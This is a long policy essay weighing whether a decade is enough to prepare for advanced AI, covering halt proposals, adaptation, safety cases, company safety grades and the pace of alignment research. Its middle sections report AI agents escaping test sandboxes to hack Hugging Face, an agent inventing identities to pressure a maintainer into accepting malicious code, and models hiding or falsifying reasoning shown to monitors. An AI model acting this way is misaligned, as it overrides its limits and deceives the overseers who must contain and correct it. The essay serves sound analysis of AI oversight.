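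The case for a halt with no end date also rests on the assumption that waiting does little harm compared with the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He argues that everyone now alive will otherwise die, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. His analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer wait, and so might someone who agrees with MIRI that superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone.

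### Could a halt last that long?

At that rate of failure, an agreement would have about an 18% chance of lasting 25 years and about a 6% chance of lasting the 40 years needed for widespread intelligence enhancement. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who suspect a secret project might one day have to choose between letting it win and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

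One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post was more hopeful, and thought that a century's delay might let the great powers go from hostility to friendship, as France and Germany have since the 1920s. But those two countries were at war within 15 years of 1926. Relations between the great powers could also improve over a century and still include a disaster in the second decade, and one breakdown could be enough to restart the race.

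The halt also cannot begin until governments agree to it, and MIRI's drafters acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is yet worried enough to do so. ControlAI is trying to change that, and by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and built a coalition of more than 110 in the United Kingdom (ControlAI, 2026). *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a review of ControlAI's plan written for a policy exercise, warned that the proposed treaty would probably struggle in China because it misjudges how a one-party state works.

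### Better algorithms could end the delay early

A reader of *A Narrow Path* said its main weakness was that monitoring large data centres would do little to stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would take fewer than 10²² operations after about five and a half years, and nobody would have to report it. Over 20 years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of improvement.

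MIRI proposes banning the research. It says such bans are normally a bad idea, but sees no other way to keep the limits on chips effective. It believes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also verify that permitted training runs used only approved methods. ControlAI proposes forbidding AI systems from improving other AI systems, but limits the rule to systems found by mathematical optimisation. One reader pointed out that this still covers nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT.

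Habryka would let research on algorithms continue and rely on a shortage of chips to slow it down. How well that works depends on how much of the progress needs large experiments. If about 90% of it does, as one commenter on Plan A estimated, and the shortage stopped all of that, the remaining tenth would make training about 12% more efficient each year. That is a ninefold gain over 20 years, which a halt could easily withstand. But the 90% is only one person's estimate, and a chip shortage would not protect against a new approach that never needed many chips. Scher and colleagues admit that only the research ban in their own agreement would guard against such an approach.

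The most drastic suggestion in the AI Futures Project discussion was to destroy much of the world's stock of chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Its proposer thinks that rebuilding them and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed agreement. One of the scenario's authors called the idea plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would have a much larger advantage if nobody else had any. If its algorithms became 10 to 100 times more efficient during the 2030s, the project might by 2040 be only a few years from automating AI research. The proposer replied that spies would probably find such a project, and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years of use.

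## The view that society can adapt as AI spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, slowly enough for people to deal with most problems as they appear. They think it is a mistake to plan as Plan A and the proposed halts do, by assuming that superintelligence will arrive at some point and that alignment must be solved before then. Technologies they call "normal" can still have large effects. Electricity and the internet are among their examples, and in a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described AI as a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution.

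They therefore accept that AI will be transformative, but not that there is one date by which society has to be ready. They expect the effects to reach different sectors at different times. A hospital needs to be ready when its doctors start relying on AI for diagnosis, and a court when its judges start relying on AI. People also have some control over these dates, since a regulator can refuse to approve a product that isn't safe yet.

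### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. In his keynote, Narayanan placed the most emphasis on a last stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Programmers already have capable models and coding agents (AI systems that write and test software on their own), and are learning to use them well. In the last stage, companies might stop buying software and have AI write their own. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in programming.

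His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through belts and gears. Owners gained little when they replaced only the engine with an electric one. The gains came once they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the production line, which also changed how they trained and hired workers. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a visible effect on productivity. The same delay, counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, would last until about 2062. A ten-year horizon would end 14 years into it.

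Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the illness first. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

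Unreliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The benchmarks his team examined would give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A firm can safely give the first agent the tasks it succeeds at, but someone has to check everything the second one does.

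The comparison with electricity is weakened by the fact that electricity could not help anyone redesign a factory. AI may be able to plan its own introduction, write the software that connects it to a firm's records and train the staff. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from those that don't. Neither would remove the slowest steps. Narayanan points out that testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, however quickly a computer finds the drug. But many office jobs involve no such trials, so the 40-year precedent is much less convincing for them.

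### How fast AI has spread so far

Figures for 2026 show that many people have tried AI but far fewer have changed how they work. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December, and the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing.

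Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar pattern in 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. People had started using it faster than they took up personal computers, which reached 20% of adults in three years, but computers were expensive and their owners probably used them for more hours. It is still unclear from the newer surveys whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies once hours of use are counted, but they make it hard to believe that most firms will have reorganised themselves within the next two or three years. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

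National averages are much less useful for judging how soon AI could become dangerous. That depends more on AI research, where adoption has been very fast. According to METR's report on Anthropic, the company has already changed how it works.

The obstacles that Ege Erdil expects to delay full automation would also slow AI research. In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argued that replacing workers requires many abilities that AI still lacked, and that good results on reasoning tests are a poor guide to how soon AI will gain them. He also argued that automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would limit how much they could speed up AI research.

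This argument is about what AI can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is mainly about what people do with it, so either could be right even if the other is wrong. If Erdil is wrong and AI matches the best experts in 2028, hospitals and courts would still need years to change. But even Erdil's median forecast of 2040 leaves much less time than the several decades that factories needed.

### Resilience instead of a deadline

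If nobody can say which harms will come first, it makes sense to get better at handling harm in general. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, the capacity of a system to take a shock and keep working. They recommend early warning systems, rules for reporting accidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for people who defend computer networks. These would be useful whether or not superintelligence is near. They also favour openly released models and competition between developers, while admitting that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously on these two policies and be ready to change course.

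They oppose relying on nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it creates a single point of failure. If someone steals a restricted model or finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that has focused on restricting access will have few other defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed adaptation as a complement to limits on development, so a person can support both resilience and a slowdown.

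The history of the internet offers some support for relying on resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers in response. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to everyone for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

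The same essay concedes that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model on the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need years to replace old software. Schools, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended too. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has done little to improve resilience, because that requires many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few AI companies is simpler. Slow institutional change gives workers time to adjust, but it also delays the defences everyone needs, and most of the work on them hasn't started.

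### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's idea of an "adaptation buffer" is a way to estimate how much time defenders get. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she notes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where bomb-makers need less uranium every year. Inspectors could track the uranium at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

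The buffer is the period between a clear warning that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and the date when that ability is widely available. A defence will be ready in time if work on it starts as soon as the warning comes and takes less time than the buffer. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models, so that the ability becomes widely available later, or researchers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that the warning comes earlier.

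Current buffers are short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that openly downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the general gap at a few months at most. With a seven-month gap, a hospital that needed two years to replace its vulnerable systems would have to start 17 months before any AI could exploit them. Some of the measures Toner lists, such as stockpiling protective equipment, might be finished in seven months, but others, such as developing a universal flu vaccine, almost certainly could not.

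For misuse, having ten years therefore matters less than how far apart dangerous AI abilities arrive. Defenders might keep up if the abilities arrive one at a time, with warning. But if several arrive in the last two years, the first eight will have helped only those who prepared for threats they had not yet seen. Toner says she doesn't much like our chances if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control all come within a few years.

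### Harm before anyone has adopted the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would trust it with anything more important. An AI would have to behave well in many minor roles before people gave it a major one.

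The obvious objection is that a dangerous model can do harm before its developer releases it. This happened on a limited scale at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and it had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of those abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been passing messages to one another through an internal software store since May, and in early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. Trying to solve the test, they then used a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

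*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), by PBS News, reports that the attack went on for several days and that independent researchers found hundreds of agents had taken part. Anthropic reported that its models had also broken free of their constraints during hacking tests, according to Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026). In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent that nobody had told to deceive anyone tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it.

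One reply is that these were ordinary security failures. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not gone rogue, because it was doing what it was asked, though it cheated. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, as a resilient organisation should. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, adds that agents can overwhelm the internet's defences by using familiar human methods much faster. If so, better passwords and quicker repairs would stop many such attacks, whether a person or an AI was behind them.

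This is a good defence of resilience, but it doesn't support the claim that slow adoption provides time. The attack by OpenAI's research model on another company didn't depend on any hospital or bank adopting the model, and the agents obtained access that nobody had granted them. OpenAI's report says that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but the harm occurred at an earlier stage than the one those guardrails protected.

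Companies also have to disclose such incidents before outsiders can learn from them and adapt. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that similar cases could go unreported. It cites two that came to light only later, one in May involving RubyGems (a service that distributes software) and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

### Which risks the argument covers

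The case for adaptation is strongest for harms that grow as more people use AI, such as job losses, biased decisions, inequality and mass surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these the most important risks if AI is a normal technology. Slow adoption gives governments a chance to notice these harms and respond, but they may not take it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of social media, where regulators were slow to act partly because it was hard to show which harms the products had caused. Their essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it is secret and follows different rules.

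The adaptation argument only partly covers misuse, because attackers can move faster than institutions. AI takeover is the hardest problem for it to address. Toner says her argument doesn't apply to takeover, because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and treat even deceptive AI as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a system's internal workings, using other AI to detect deception, and limiting what the system can reach. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people assisted by AI. If they are wrong about that, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it, which is what worries MIRI.

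In July Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that it would lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at those requiring creativity. He illustrated this gap with a remark by Dwarkesh Patel about how little AI had discovered. By November Patel had changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. That weakens Narayanan's example more than his distinction, since a computer can check a proof but can't easily judge which research idea is worth a year's work.

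The best test of the condition is whether AI can do research on AI by itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. AI can still greatly speed up a laboratory whose people choose the questions, so this result is consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic. But METR's finding does suggest that much of the acceleration could come before any agent passes such a test. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models, as an early warning.

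## What would count as being ready

People who disagree about whether ten years is enough often have different standards of readiness in mind. One standard is that someone has found a safety measure and shown that it works. Another is that every leading developer uses it. A third is that governments enforce it, so that developers can't choose to skip it.

The gap between these standards can be large, as it is for the safeguards that stop chatbots from helping with dangerous requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that expert testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, and by late 2025 needed several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement in one generation of models. But every system could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies. Whitehead (2026), in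 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models still differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, doing worst. Rules are also hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

The three views of the ten-year question use different standards for readiness. MIRI cares mainly about whether a solution is known, and wants governments to enforce a halt until it is. The AI Futures Project also wants enforcement first, but would let AI systems find much of the solution during the slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about whether solutions are used, by hospitals, courts and network defenders as much as by AI companies. A person can therefore believe that researchers will solve alignment by 2036 and still think the world won't be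 ready, because every leading developer would have to adopt the method and the reluctant ones would have to be compelled to.

The right standard depends on the harm. If a single careless company could lose control of a superintelligence, a method that eight out of nine developers use may protect nobody. If the problem is biased hiring software, the same level of adoption would remove most of it.

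### What preparation has to contain

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of the most capable AI into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as mass job losses, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Preparation has to address all three. A written policy shows only that somebody intends to be ready, so each item below includes an example of a test it could fail. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

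| Preparation | A test it would have to pass |
|---|---|
| Evidence that a model is aligned | The developer's tests expose models that researchers have made misaligned on purpose, even when those models recognise the test |
| Monitoring that works | Safeguards stop a model that researchers have built to get past them |
| Protection of model weights | Hired attackers with the resources of a major state fail to copy them |
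| A regulator able to stop a release | Officials can lawfully block a model within days, by published standards, and can block its use inside the company too |
| Verification of other countries' conduct | Inspectors find chips that a cooperating government has hidden as a trial |
| Plans for lost jobs | In a regional trial, support reaches people within weeks of losing their work |
| Plans for emergencies | In an unannounced drill, a named official orders a shutdown and the developer carries it out |

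The United States has gone furthest in stopping releases. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which made them unavailable to the public. OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and released it generally on 9 July, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Officials can therefore stop a release, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, objects that Congress never gave them explicit authority to do so. Outsiders also can't judge the officials' decisions, because the White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting models, as Forlini (2026) reported in August in *‘Baffling’: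 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Congress has passed none of the three bills that would give this power a basis in law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It also deals most directly with harm before release. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. A regulator that controlled only public releases could have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased research model.

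That attack is also relevant to monitoring. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic. These began in internal environments, so they are weak evidence about public products, but much better evidence that two leading developers could not reliably contain their own agents.

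Verification, jobs and emergencies are further behind. Plan A estimates how many chips inspectors could find, but a calculation can't show how well inspectors would do against a government trying to fool them. On jobs, an open letter in July called for action on near-term economic disruption, but that is only a request for a plan. On emergencies, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the US government's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents. Officials can learn from these reports that something has gone wrong, but the reports don't settle who then does what. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want agencies to plan for the sudden arrival of very capable AI as they plan for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Under their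 proposal, agencies would reassess those plans after specific observable events, such as AI carrying out more than half of AI research.

### Safety cases

Passing a list of tests isn't enough to show that a system is safe, because the list may be incomplete. A safety case is meant to address this problem with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a given use. Industries such as nuclear power relied on safety cases long before AI developers adopted them.

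Suppose a company wants a new model to write code on its own servers. To support the claim that the model will not cause a catastrophe there, the company can argue that the model would not try, or that it would fail if it did. The first argument needs evidence about the model's goals. The second depends on smaller claims, for example that a monitor checks every action, that the monitor catches sabotage when experts attempt it, and that the model cannot reach its own weights. Each of these needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them. If the company later gives the model access to the internet, some of the claims may no longer hold, and the company has to make the case again.

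In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, made safety cases central to his account of what an AI developer has to achieve. He expected that once AI had nearly human-level autonomy, Anthropic could no longer list in advance every test a model must pass, so it would instead commit to making a safety case that met broad criteria. It would also need a separate case for the tests themselves, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Bowman thought progress would be easier to measure on safeguards that hold against a hostile model than on the model's goals. He thought the best evidence about goals might come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

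One reader doubted this in a reply to *The Checklist*, giving the most detailed form of interpretability less than a 10% chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. The reader's proposal relied more on containing the AI, but it too would probably fail to keep the risk of takeover, escape or severe sabotage below 0.5% for as long as AI stayed near the human level.

A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog was more pessimistic. It said researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know if they did. The second judgement matters as much as the first, because a careful safety case for a method has to fail if nobody can show that the method works, even if it is sound. In that situation, the world is not ready in any sense that would justify going ahead.

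In Bowman's account, the teams that build the safeguards write the case, a separate team at the company looks for flaws in it, and the board makes the final decision on whether it succeeds, with outside help. He considered the lack of trusted outside judges the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address. He hoped for organisations so widely respected that a developer who avoided them would look suspicious. The reader thought the need for outside judges was even greater, because Anthropic's leaders would probably persuade the board to defer to experts who agreed with them.

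### Bowman's checklist and what has happened since

*The Checklist* divides the work into three stages. Bowman offered it as his own view and expected most people at Anthropic to disagree with at least a few major points.

Most of the work belongs in the preparation stage, which lasts until AI can replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. The developer has to learn how to get a great deal of useful research out of such systems safely, and build safeguards that would hold even if the systems were trying to do harm. It has to protect its model weights from all but the most sophisticated state attackers. It needs to have tests for each level of danger ready one level early, because designing a good test takes many attempts. It also has to be able to pause for an unknown length of time and survive the cost.

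In the next stage, AI at about the human level does much of the safety research. Before this stage ends, the developer must either completely solve alignment for far more capable systems or solve a problem almost as hard, such as making an AI that reliably accepts correction. The developer must also protect its model weights from the world's best-resourced states. Bowman listed no tasks for the following stage, when AI is broadly superhuman, "because we hope not to have any". A developer that had not succeeded by then probably could not recover from a major mistake.

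The reader thought the strongest security had to come earlier. Other states will have strong reasons to steal AI once it makes the people who improve it more than five times as productive, which could happen well before it is superhuman. The reader also wanted at least five years between human-level and wildly superhuman AI, similar to the delay in Plan A. Bowman's stages include no such delay, and he thought the second stage could end abruptly.

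Two years later, METR's report on Anthropic suggests that the company is close to the second stage or already in it. Several tasks from the first stage are unfinished, as Bowman predicted, and developers have moved backwards on one of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Anthropic made this change in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before going further.

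Bowman had proposed the LeCun Test for such rules. Rules pass if they would make another developer that adopted them behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious, even if the person in charge there thought the dangers were mostly nonsense. The difference between passing and failing is close to the difference between a measure that governments enforce and one that companies use. The pause pledges failed an easier test, since the companies that made them later loosened them.

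Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. Bowman wanted outside judges with no conflict of interest, and auditors hired by the companies themselves may not meet that condition.

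Bowman also wanted researchers to turn early signs of danger into demonstrations clear enough to convince policymakers. OpenAI's agents accidentally provided one with the attack on Hugging Face, after which members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened.

### How outsiders and insiders rate the present state

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded six months earlier, four received a lower grade this time and only Meta received a higher one.

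Companies scored lowest on "existential safety", roughly whether they have a credible plan for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. Grades in this area had also been Ds and Fs the previous December (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). The reviewers gave some credit for interpretability and for monitoring models' written reasoning, but they objected that "detection is not prevention". They also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

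These grades are informed opinions, and they measure conduct more than results. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and company disclosures, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A secretive company with good practices would get low grades. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

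AI company employees have information that the index's graders lack. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, which is the problem the index's reviewers had worried about. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want to stop training new models.

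Employees who talk to a reporter about their fears are probably more worried than their average colleague, and outsiders can't examine the models. But the companies' replies did little to contradict the employees. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If the employees are right, nobody yet has a method for making the most capable systems safe, so willing companies and new laws wouldn't be enough.

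### Why the slowest item matters more than the average

Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. If the six areas count about equally, cutting the D+ to an F would lower its overall score from 2.66 to about 2.44, which is still a C+. The company could therefore abandon its work on existential safety and keep the best grade in the industry. Averaging the areas is a reasonable way to compare companies' general conduct, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to build a superintelligence, because openness about a system that nobody can control does not make up for the lack of control.

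The same applies to time. Suppose, with invented figures, that six of the seven preparations in the table take three years each and the other takes 15. If all seven are necessary, the world will not be ready for 15 years, even if work on all of them starts today. That is longer than the ten years available, although the average preparation takes less than five. Halving the time for the six quick ones would lower the average to about three and a half years, but the world would still need 15 years to be ready.

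This reasoning holds only for items that are necessary, and some can substitute for others. While AI is near the human level, good monitoring might make up for weak evidence about its goals, in which case only the quicker of the two has to be finished. Bowman didn't expect that to work for far more capable systems. Other items depend on each other. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without monitoring, so poor security can undo good work on other items.

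The preparations are needed at different times, so even a fairly quick one could leave the world unready if it is needed very soon. If securing the weights takes four years and AI research is automated in two, security will be two years late. Past research and regulation provide some evidence of how long the technical work and the laws will take.

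## How long technical safety research takes

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. No AI developer has set a clearer deadline for alignment research. That deadline is July 2027, but after ten months OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for meeting it.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the project, called Superalignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI planned for the team to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was aligned, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align more capable systems. As part of the check, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then,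 to be used over the four years. It admitted that the team might fail, and it expected the team both to solve the problem and to convince other researchers that it had.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the project, who said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

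Starting safety research early may help a great deal. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips between customers, capability research and safety research during an 18-month takeoff. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, so the company does best to devote many of its chips to safety at the start. In one scenario, moving extra chips from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%, though Gan assumed the 75% rather than estimating it. Concentrating the work early could also be a mistake if safety research became much more productive later, which is what OpenAI hoped automated researchers would achieve. But those researchers had to be aligned first, and a pledge that OpenAI could put off fulfilling until the fourth year would have done little to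 help with that.

More people left after the team ended. Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left by August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. The company's leaders said they would focus more on testing the models they were developing and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the eight, have since published related work with Anthropic.

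OpenAI's Superalignment team had less than a quarter of its planned four years and far fewer chips than it expected, so its record is poor evidence that four years was too short. It is better evidence of how easily a company can interrupt a long project. Researchers may therefore get fewer than ten years of work out of a ten-year period. No one else has met OpenAI's goal either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, states that "alignment is not solved".

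### Serial and parallel work

Even with all its chips, the team might have needed more than four years. Money and staff help most with parallel work, which people can do at the same time, such as trying thousands of prompts on a model. They help less with serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose alignment takes ten serial steps of 18 months each. The work then takes 15 years however many people the project hires, or five years if AI makes each step three times faster.

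In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI imagined that alignment needed 1,000 person-years of research. He supposed that 900 of them came in five-year pieces that 180 people could do in parallel, and the other 100 came in four pieces that each took 25 years from start to finish. Even if a government hired a million researchers, the work would still take 25 years. Soares was arguing against research that advances both alignment and AI capabilities, which people often defend by saying it helps alignment more. If such research contributes to the parallel work but brings superintelligence closer, it uses up time that the serial work needs.

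The 25-year figure is hypothetical, and nobody knows whether any part of alignment research would take that long. One of Soares's historical examples of serial work is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which took about eight years from first insight to finished theory. A comparable effort could just fit into a decade if somebody started soon and chose the right problem. Choosing the right problem would be hard, because researchers don't agree on what it is.

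Adding researchers helps only so much, even when the work isn't strictly serial. Epoch AI points out that doubling a factory's inputs will at least double its output, whereas two teams that make the same discovery have achieved no more than one team would. Backing many different approaches raises the chance that one of them is right, but it doesn't make the right one finish sooner.

Unlike hiring, AI could shorten the serial steps themselves, but it would have to do so early enough. In the ten-step example, if a threefold speed-up began after five years, the work would finish in a little over eight. If the speed-up began more than seven and a half years from now, the work would take longer than a decade.

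AI may speed up capability research as well. Suppose that at today's pace transformative AI is ten years away and the safety research takes 15 years. If AI makes both kinds of research three times faster from the start, safety researchers finish in five years, but transformative AI arrives in three years and four months. The speed-up shortens their delay from five years to 20 months. They would finish on time only if AI helped safety research more than capability research, or if governments held capabilities back, as Plan A proposes.

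AI may speed up only part of each step. Researchers have to run experiments, but they also have to decide which ones are worth running and what the results mean. The table uses invented figures to show how much the balance between these two kinds of work could matter.

| What AI speeds up | Length of each step | Time for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 15 years |
| Everything, threefold | 6 months | 5 years |
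| Only experiments, tenfold, when they fill 12 of the 18 months | 7.2 months | 6 years |
| Only experiments, tenfold, when they fill 6 of the 18 months | 12.6 months | 10.5 years |

In the last case, the research would still need ten years of human judgement even if experiments were instant. Whether a decade is enough therefore depends heavily on which parts of safety research AI can take over.

### Where AI already speeds up safety research

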